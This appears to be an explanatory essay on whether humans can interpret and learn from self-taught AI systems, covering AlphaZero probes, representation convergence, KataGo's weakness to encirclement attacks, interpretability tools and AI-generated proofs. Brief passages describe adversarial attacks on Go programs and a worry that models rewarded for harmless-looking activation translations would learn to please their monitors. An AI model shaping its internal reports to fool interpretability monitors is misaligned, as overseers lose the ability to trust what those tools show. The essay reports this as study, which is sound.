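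People can recognise skill without interpreting the system that has it. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish, nobody had translated the numbers in its network into beliefs about chess. Spectators could still judge its skill from the score, without having to understand its moves.

They could do this because they already knew what counts as winning. That knowledge also gave them a rough understanding of how the engine played. Dennett estimates that knowing a chess player's aim usually lets an observer rule out about 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave about three in a position with 30. An observer much weaker than the engine will often be wrong about which of the three is best, but can still predict that the engine will win. So people can understand a system well enough to predict the result without understanding how it gets there.

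Suppose someone secretly trains a chess engine to move its king to the far side of the board as quickly as possible. Spectators who thought it was trained to win would see its king walk into danger and conclude that it was hopeless at chess. Once they learned the real aim, they could count the moves it took and compare it with other engines. They could recognise its skill without seeing any point in the aim, as long as they could describe the aim and measure progress towards it.

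An engine that lost every game would be harder to interpret. If it lost even to opponents that were trying to lose, chance would be a poor explanation, and spectators could be confident that it was good at steering games towards defeat. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that spectators could not tell from the games alone whether the engine was a brilliant player that wanted to lose or a perverse one that wanted to win but always chose the worst move.

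On Dennett's account, attributing an aim to a system is useful when it helps an observer predict what the system will do. "Trying to win" does this because it lets an observer predict positions they have never seen. "Doing whatever it does" is an aim that any system always achieves, so it would make even a random player perfectly skilled, but an observer can't use it to predict the next move without already knowing that move. If people can't think of any aim that helps them predict a system's behaviour better than chance, that behaviour gives them no evidence that the system is skilled, though someone else might find an aim they had missed.

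### How much people could fail to understand

Davidson's argument, if it works, rules out recognising an intelligence with which people have nothing in common. It doesn't rule out large partial failures of interpretation. Charity requires people to agree with a system about most things, but most beliefs are ordinary. A machine might agree with people about the positions of chairs, the days of the week and the sum of any two numbers, and also have a few ideas that nobody could translate. If those ideas were responsible for everything it did better than people, people could recognise it as intelligent by Davidson's standard but not understand the most important parts of its thinking.

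A small share of untranslatable ideas could also affect a large share of a system's plans. Suppose people can translate 99 per cent of the steps in a machine's reasoning, and the rest occur at random. They could translate every step of a 100-step plan about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and every step of a 500-step plan less than 1 per cent of the time. One missing step may not matter if people can see what comes before and after it, but they could not check for themselves that the step was sound.

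## Whether machines form human concepts without being shown them

According to the argument from selection, training ignores how a system reaches its results, so the numbers inside a system that has learned without people will probably have little to do with human ideas. Under the natural-abstraction hypothesis, however, the same summaries of the world are useful to every learner, so some of those numbers should match concepts people already have. Researchers have looked inside enough systems to begin to test these expectations.

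### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Some networks that sort photographs contain units that respond to snow or to mountain tops. This is not very surprising, because people took the photographs and often chose the categories. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in a network that had learned chess only from its own games. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

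AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each square of the board. To find out whether these contained a particular concept, the team used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activations:

1. The researchers write the concept as a program that gives every position a number. For "has both bishops" the number is 1 or 0. For "mobility" it is a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's.
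2. They run up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and record the activations **z** at one layer.
3. They choose weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**z** + *b* comes as close as possible to the concept's number. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, so the formula can use only a small share of the activations.
4. They test the formula on positions that they did not use to choose the weights.

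For concepts with a range of values, the score is

*r*² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The formula has to be simple, because a more powerful one could calculate the concept from the positions of the pieces. As controls, the team trained the same kind of probe on the raw board and tried to predict random numbers from the activations. The network can't add information about the position to what the board already contains, by the data-processing inequality, but it can put that information into a form that a simple formula can use. McGrath and colleagues compare this to a picture with its pixels scrambled, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand.

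The team took some of the concepts from the hand-written rules that Stockfish used to evaluate positions, and wrote another 116. It probed the network at many points during a training run of a million steps. Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Stockfish's overall score for a position was barely readable before 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, probes of the tenth layer and beyond predicted this score with an *r*² above 0.75, so their squared errors were less than a quarter of those from always guessing the average score.

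Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and did so more accurately in later layers. The network was therefore computing something about the opponent's replies before the search began. Early in training, AlphaZero's forecast of the result depended mainly on the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, so their appearance was not due to the particular random starting weights.

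These results are evidence that training tends to produce at least some human concepts, even in a system that has never seen a human game. Stockfish's rules come from centuries of human play, and AlphaZero's network developed a good approximation of the score those rules produce.

### What a probe cannot show

Most of the concepts that probes failed to detect concerned pawns, but AlphaZero may still have had these concepts. There are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board, so information about them may be spread over many activations, and the penalty on a probe's weights prevents it from using all of those activations.

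A successful probe is also hard to interpret, because the activations may track something that merely tends to occur alongside the concept. Researchers can try to settle this by changing one concept and observing the effect, but changing one chess concept often changes another. Suppose Black's queen is shielding the black king and White can capture the queen. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so the researcher would have changed two concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues could also alter the activations directly, but this might put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

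The main limitation of probes here is that somebody has to specify a concept before a probe can look for it, so they can't find ideas that no person has had. A probe's errors sometimes give a clue to what it misses. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest wrong, the team found 12 in which its estimate was too favourable to White, and in all of them White could take the black queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, so its score for the position ignores them, but AlphaZero's network had taken them into account. A chess player can easily understand this difference. Others may be harder to understand, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games.

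### Comparing pictures with captions

Another way to look for shared concepts is to compare networks with one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences would be two kinds of shadow cast by the same reality.

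Huh and colleagues tested this with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers find the ten others with the most similar numbers. They then find the ten captions most similar to its caption, and count how many items appear in both groups. The alignment score is the average share of the ten that match:

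score = |*N*(picture) ∩ *N*(caption)| / 10.

With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this showed strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences. They also found that, among 78 vision networks, the more capable ones were more alike.

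"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer internal organisations work well for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions. In the argument from selection, these pressures would make training much more likely to produce some organisations than others, though people might still be unable to understand the ones it favours.

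For one family of networks, Huh and colleagues could derive the result of training. These networks learn to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together. In the ideal case, training makes the similarity between them equal to

log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + a constant.

Suppose thunder occurs in 1 per cent of moments overall but in half of the moments near a flash of lightning. The ratio is 50, so the network treats thunder and lightning as similar. If a camera and a written diary each recorded every event in their own one-to-one code, the probabilities would be the same in both, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some support for this in colours. They arranged colours by how often they occurred together in photographs, then did the same with text, and both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

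But real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. No caption conveys everything about watching a total eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that networks with access to different information can't converge completely.

### How much of the agreement survives

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks could appear more alike even when they had nothing in common. Some measures of similarity give a higher score because a network uses more numbers for each item. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and one pair may score well by chance.

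To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured how high the scores were by chance. After this correction, most of the evidence for a shared overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items were close neighbours, but not about how far apart they were.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing more similar is available. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision network may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When the team increased the collection to 15 million pairs, the alignment score fell from 0.135 to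 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the fall.

The score held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. They concluded that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They compared the two kinds of network to animals with different senses, such as a bat that perceives echoes and a tick that perceives warmth.

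They also found that the upward trend did not continue among recent language models ranked by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge again aligned more closely with vision networks. The correlation was 0.66 across 21 models, and still 0.59 after the researchers cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Alignment scores rose to just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind.

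Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and scores on a mathematics test. Agreement about pictures may therefore be weak evidence about mathematics and programming, the fields where systems can improve furthest without people.

Others doubt that more capable networks will close the gap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear formula can convert existing vision representations into language ones. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the networks become.

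*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. Suppose something in a network responds to horses, but also to cows on dark nights. It might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. A correlation can't show which meaning is correct. This problem applies equally to probes of AlphaZero and to comparisons between networks.

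Even perfect alignment between these networks would be weak evidence about a system that learned without people, because people wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so human concepts shaped the training data for both kinds of network. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A fairer test would compare networks trained on data that nobody had selected, such as readings from a robot's sensors.

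### A circuit that evolved on a chip

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to configure a circuit without human design ideas (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can change. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

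Thompson began with random configurations. He loaded each one onto the real chip, played it both tones and measured how much its output differed between them. He bred more offspring from the best configurations, combining parts of their designs and adding random changes. After several thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Thompson had limited it to a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, and Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that it had no clock and no external components. An engineer would normally want one or the other, because a 10 kHz wave takes tens of thousands of times longer to repeat than a signal takes to pass through a cell.

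Thompson fixed cells at constant values to find out which of the 100 mattered. Fewer than 40 did, but some of those had no connecting path to the rest of the working circuit. Fixing one of these unconnected cells still made the circuit perform worse. They may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. It relied on physical details, specific to one piece of silicon, that digital designers deliberately ignore.

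Thompson and a colleague later explained part of the circuit. It seemed to do nothing while the incoming wave was high. Within 200 billionths of a second after the wave fell, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended. They traced what several parts of the circuit did after the pulse, but they could not explain how it retained the pulse's length when they could detect no activity during the pulse.

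Thompson's circuit is good evidence for the argument from selection. He rewarded only the output, and evolution produced a mechanism that no engineer would have chosen or could fully explain. The mechanism is therefore opaque, but there is no evidence that it is unlearnable, since whatever retains the length of the pulse is presumably an ordinary physical effect that better measurements could reveal.

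Thompson's task was also very narrow, since the circuit had to pass only one test on one chip in one laboratory. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that do many tasks well, and they accept that a special-purpose system may use shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world. If Thompson had scored every design on several chips at different temperatures, designs that relied on the quirks of one chip would have been less likely to be selected. AlphaZero also had only one aim, but it had to pursue it in an enormous variety of positions.

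### Radio chips that look random

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University got similarly strange results when designing something practical, chips for high-frequency wireless signals. They described their method in Nature Communications in 2024. The shapes of the metal on such a chip guide electromagnetic waves. Engineers usually start with a few standard shapes and adjust their dimensions. The Princeton group instead trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of metal would behave, then searched for patterns that behaved as they wanted. This took minutes, and many of the results looked like random arrangements of small squares.

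Sengupta said that people cannot really understand these layouts, but that the layouts can perform better than conventional ones. He also said that engineers still had to correct mistakes in the designs. Engineers know what each chip is for, because people specified it, and they can predict its behaviour accurately from the laws of electromagnetism. They lack a short account of why one pattern works better than another, and as with the endgame tablebase, there may not be one. Engineers may prefer standard shapes partly because people can reason about them one at a time. A search without this constraint can choose from many more designs.

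### Go programs that lose to encirclement

A capable system can also lack a concept that people find easy. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human player. In 2022 researchers trained another program to beat KataGo by having it play many games against a fixed copy. The new program, which human amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

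The attacking program's main method is to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then gradually surround the resulting ring of KataGo's stones from outside. A competent amateur would see the danger, but KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and in 2023 used it, without help from a computer, to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

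KataGo must have something like the concept of a group in danger, because playing Go well requires it. But its concept seems to differ from the human one when the stones form a ring. A network might misjudge such a group if it added up the group's empty points by passing a running total from stone to stone, since the total could travel around the ring and include the same points twice. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play had done little to correct the error.

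This is a practical case of the disjunction problem. A researcher who probed KataGo for "group in danger" using positions from ordinary games might get an excellent score and conclude that it had the human concept. The difference between KataGo's concept and the human one would appear only in positions the test left out. McGrath and colleagues' probes of AlphaZero used positions from human games, so the same doubt applies to them.

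Researchers later trained Go programs on examples of the attack and also tried a different network design. Some of these programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained opponents still beat them, mostly with variations of it. Even with examples, the programs did not learn the general rule that a person can grasp from one explanation.

### How far researchers can read a network

Other methods look for concepts without a list drawn up in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. This is a second network that rewrites a set of activations **x** as a sum of "features":

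**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activations, and *f* measures how strongly it is present. Training reduces the error in this sum and penalises using many features at once. The largest version had 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active for any one piece of a word. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and others responded to sarcasm or mistakes in code. When the researchers turned a feature up or down, the model's output changed in a way that fitted their interpretation, which is better evidence for that interpretation than a correlation.

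The features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, and Templeton and colleagues described the set as incomplete. In the largest version, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million pieces of text. Claude also learned from human writing, so one would expect it to contain some human concepts.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a later method that turns activations directly into English sentences. For example, when Claude was asked to complete a rhyming couplet, the method translated its activations from before it wrote the line as plans for possible rhymes. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that these translations can contain false claims and depend on which layer researchers examine, so they need independent checks. He also worries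 that rewarding models for harmless-looking translations would teach them to satisfy whoever reads the translations.

English is a natural choice for translating the ideas of a model that learned from English. With a system trained without human language, a translator could put an unfamiliar idea into the nearest familiar words, a mistake that Davidson's principle of charity allows. Unusual cases, such as a ring of stones on a Go board, would be a good test of the translator's output.

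Researchers disagree about how fully they can hope to explain a network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about individual neurons, the basic units of a network. They found that people could describe neurons concisely and predict when each would respond, though many researchers had considered neurons too complicated to study one by one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, however, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now concentrates on specific problems where it can measure progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

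Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people could interpret. This had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

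## Whether people can learn what self-taught game programs know

People can learn from a network without understanding all of it. A chess player can study a program's moves and try the same ideas in other games, so an opaque skill may still be teachable. By the 1980s Donald Michie, who built the matchbox machine, was asking what a program would have to be like for people to follow it and learn from it.

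### Michie's human window

In *The Creative Computer*, Michie (1984) described a Dutch steel mill whose output fell after it installed automatic controls in 1975. The operators didn't fully understand the control programs, so they intervened only when something had clearly gone wrong, which was often too late. Michie argued that people can supervise a program properly only if it falls within what he called the human window.

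Michie placed programs on a scale from memory to calculation. One end is a table that lists the right action for every situation. People can look up an action in it, but the table doesn't give the reason for that action. The other end is a program that tries every possible move, every reply and so on. This method is easy to understand, but nobody could carry it out in their head, because there may be millions of positions to consider. Michie estimated that a person makes about 18 mental distinctions a second and holds about seven items in short-term memory. The human window is the part of the scale where a program's memory and calculation are both within human limits. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe it as the set of programs that people can both understand and carry out.

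Michie didn't think developers could bring a program into the window by adding a friendlier interface. He compared this to giving people in Dover powerful telescopes to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the Earth. He expected commercial pressure to favour methods that suit machines, and wanted developers to sacrifice some performance to make programs clearer.

Van Emden and Vellino give an example in which efficiency and clarity go together. In the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, a program can divide play into stages and search only as far as the goal of the current stage. It then needs much less memory than a complete table and much less calculation than a complete search. If memory and calculation both cost money, the cheapest program will be a compromise of this kind, and its goals will resemble the ideas of human players.

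A need to compromise between memory and calculation would be a reason for optimisation to favour systems that people can follow, but a system can make that compromise and still be beyond them. AlphaZero stores far less than a table of every chess position and searches far less than the full game tree, yet nobody could carry out its search in their head or make sense of the weights that guided it by reading them.

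### Machines that improve their users

In 1988 Michie defined three grades of machine learning:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the system also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** people who study those rules then perform better themselves.

AlphaZero on its own reaches only the weak grade. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the highest grade with inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. For instance, such a program can learn from a family tree and a list of grandparents that a parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent.

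People in the experiment could not learn a relation from examples alone, but they could apply the program's definition of it correctly. Muggleton concluded that some ideas are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once someone explains them. People's failure to learn an idea from a machine's examples is therefore weak evidence that they cannot learn it at all. However, the experiment used a program designed to write rules, and the relation was simple enough to state in a short rule. A network like AlphaZero's contains no written rules, and nobody knows how many of its abilities have short descriptions.

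### Perfect play without ideas

Endgame tables contain perfect play but no ideas. To find White's wins, a computer works backwards from checkmate:

1. It lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every position in which Black is checkmated as lost for Black.
3. It marks a position as won for White if White has a move to a position that is lost for Black.
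4. It marks a position as lost for Black if every move Black can make leads to a position that is won for White.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new to mark.

Suppose Black has only a king, which has two legal moves, and White can give checkmate after either one. The computer has already marked both resulting positions as won for White, so it marks this one as lost for Black. It finds Black's wins the same way if Black has enough pieces to win. Every position left over is a draw. When a capture is possible, the computer looks up the position after the capture in a table for fewer pieces.

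A king and queen against a lone king can form fewer than 40,000 positions, counting mirror images and rotations of the board as one. Each extra piece multiplies the number by about 60. With seven pieces, including the kings, there are about 424 trillion positions. Someone who memorised one every ten seconds without stopping would need more than 130 million years.

The longest win takes 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. The tables for eight pieces are incomplete, but they include a position where the winning side needs 584 moves to reach checkmate, a decisive capture or a decisive pawn promotion. Many of these wins would not count in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

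The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and found the experience eerie. He wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner, and compared the experience to hearing the meaning of life in Estonian. People have still learned some facts from the tables. In 1851, for example, two chess analysts proposed that a knight could draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win, although it can take 78 moves.

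### Walter Browne against the table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories took a table of moves for the chess endgame of queen against rook, covering about 4 million positions, to a conference in Toronto. Chess players had known since the eighteenth century that the queen should win. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the table. Michie reports that they failed to win again and again, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn that the defender must keep the king and rook together, but the table's moves repeatedly separated them. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but Thompson could tell them only that the moves were in the table.

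The following year the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win from a position in which perfect play takes 31 moves. After 45 moves he realised that he would not finish within 50. He studied the ending and played from a different position later that month. Rubery reports in *Mark Rubery Chess* that Browne won the rook this time on move 50, just within the limit.

Michie had argued that machines must change to suit people because people's mental structures cannot change, but Browne improved without any change to the table. One narrow win is weak evidence of how much he had learned, but other players have since turned the ending into lessons. The grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote three books based on endgame tables, divides the ending into four stages in which the attacker drives the defending king back and breaks down one defensive arrangement after another. In one stage, the key move takes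 the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. Nunn thinks even strong players need to learn this method in advance.

These lessons condense the 4 million positions into a few ideas. They don't always give the quickest win, because a slightly longer method can be easier to remember. People have therefore learned to win the ending without playing it perfectly, and they still find it difficult. In 2006 the grandmaster Alexander Morozevich had the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko and only drew. Nobody knows whether the 549-move win could be condensed in the same way.

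### New chess concepts for grandmasters

A network may be a better source of lessons than a table, because it has to use the same internal features in many different positions. The probes that researchers used on AlphaZero could find only concepts people already had. Lisa Schut, then at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues looked for new ones in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which they released in 2023 and later published in the journal PNAS. Their method had three steps:

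1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move. Such positions were likely to involve ideas it had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They recorded the network's activations **z** at each move.
3. They looked for a set of weights **v**, most of them zero, that made the score **v**·**z** higher throughout the preferred line than in the rejected ones. If the plan was to avoid something, they looked for a lower score instead.

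Each **v** was a candidate concept that might explain why AlphaZero chose one plan over another. The team checked the method by trying a version of it on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of strategic themes, the resulting weights gave the right ordering in about 92 per cent of new cases. Strengthening a concept inside the network could also help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses the concept to choose its moves.

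The team then kept only concepts that it could teach to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. The team trained the student to imitate the final version in some of these positions, then tested it on others. For comparison, the team trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

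A second filter removed concepts that were too close to human play. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 1.7 per cent of the original candidates (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017). "New" here means unusual in human games, so a grandmaster may already know some of these concepts.

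The first filter makes sense for finding good lessons, but it removes the cases in dispute. If AlphaZero has ideas that nobody could learn, they are probably among the 97.6 per cent that the team discarded. Neither the grandmasters' results nor the size of the discarded group can therefore show how common such ideas are. The team expected many candidates to be familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position, and it did not report how many it had removed for each reason. A network may also have difficulty learning an idea that a person would find easy, or learn one that a person could not.

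Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

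| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. The team describes no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice or easier puzzles may explain some of the gain. But the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

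In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and in one continuation this made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The same player's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

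Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but combining them was new and went against the usual rules of thumb. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they consider relevant to a position. For example, AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and more on space and activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts can learn new uses for familiar concepts, but weaker evidence that they can learn ideas with no human counterpart.

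Teaching also failed in at least one case. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept, where AlphaZero advanced a pawn to gain space instead of winning back material. Four examples and a fixed amount of time may have been too little to teach the concept.

The grandmasters' progress meets one requirement of Michie's highest grade, that people perform better after studying what the machine has learned. But it does not meet the strong grade, because neither AlphaZero nor the researchers expressed the concepts as rules. The grandmasters learned from examples, which the people in Muggleton's experiment had failed to do. Their advantage was years of chess, which gave them many ideas to connect with the new ones.

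### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from many more players over several years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after KataGo's own choice. They then calculated

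quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 49 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, but rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. Lee said AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

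Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence that did not appear earlier in their records. Before the new programs, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the difference to about 0.1 points. A gain of 0.60 points is small for one move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up.

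Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, and several of the team's tests count against that as a full explanation:

- About 60 per cent of professional moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which would have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised.
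- The team added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, as if the programs had played them before 2016. The rise in human novelty hardly changed.

Professionals therefore seem to have learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions, even though the programs gave them moves and win rates instead of explanations. The study can't show what they learned or prove that the programs caused the improvement, although a sudden change after decades of little progress makes other explanations less likely. The higher scores also partly reflect closer agreement with KataGo, which can be wrong, as its losses to encirclement show.

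### How much of the gap people have closed

These studies show that people can learn some of what the programs know, but none of them measures how much. One way to define the share is

share learned = (score after teaching − score before) / (program's score − score before).

AlphaZero's score on the four grandmasters' puzzles is 52 out of 52, because its own moves were the correct answers. The grandmasters' score rose from 13 to 24, so if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, they closed (24 − 13) / (52 − 13), or about 28 per cent, of the gap. That figure covers at most 13 concepts, all selected for being teachable, so it can't be generalised to all of AlphaZero's knowledge. In Go, Shin and colleagues report how much professionals improved but not how far they still were from KataGo, so the share of the gap they closed can't be calculated from the published results.

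Even with perfect teaching, some of the gap between people and programs would remain, because part of a program's strength comes from searching many continuations quickly. People can't match that even if they understand every idea involved, so a professional who still loses to KataGo may lack only its speed.

A fairer test would start with a random sample of positions in which a program chooses better moves than experts do, without first removing the ones that seem hard to teach. Researchers would give half the players the best explanations available and plenty of time, give the other half the same amount of practice without explanations, and then test both groups on new positions. Players could use a computer to check calculations, so that the test measured understanding more than speed. The ideas that players still could not use would be the most likely to be unlearnable.

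## Whether mathematicians understand what AI systems prove

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them, although a proof should be easier to learn from than a Go program's moves because it shows every step of the reasoning. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on 372 unsolved problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, Brumfiel asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* (2026) whether anyone would ever understand the result.

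Mathematicians take these results seriously. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, says in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The New York Times, 2026) that one of the October proofs would have won a person an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It is not yet clear whether people can learn the ideas in these results.

### What a checked proof leaves out

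The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3². One proof starts with *n* = 1, where the formula works. If it works for *n*, then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so it works for *n* + 1 too. Someone can check every step and still not see why the sums are squares. Another proof starts with one dot, adds an L-shaped layer of three dots to make a 2-by-2 square, then adds a layer of five to make a 3-by-3 square. The reader sees where the squares come from and can try the same idea on cubes.

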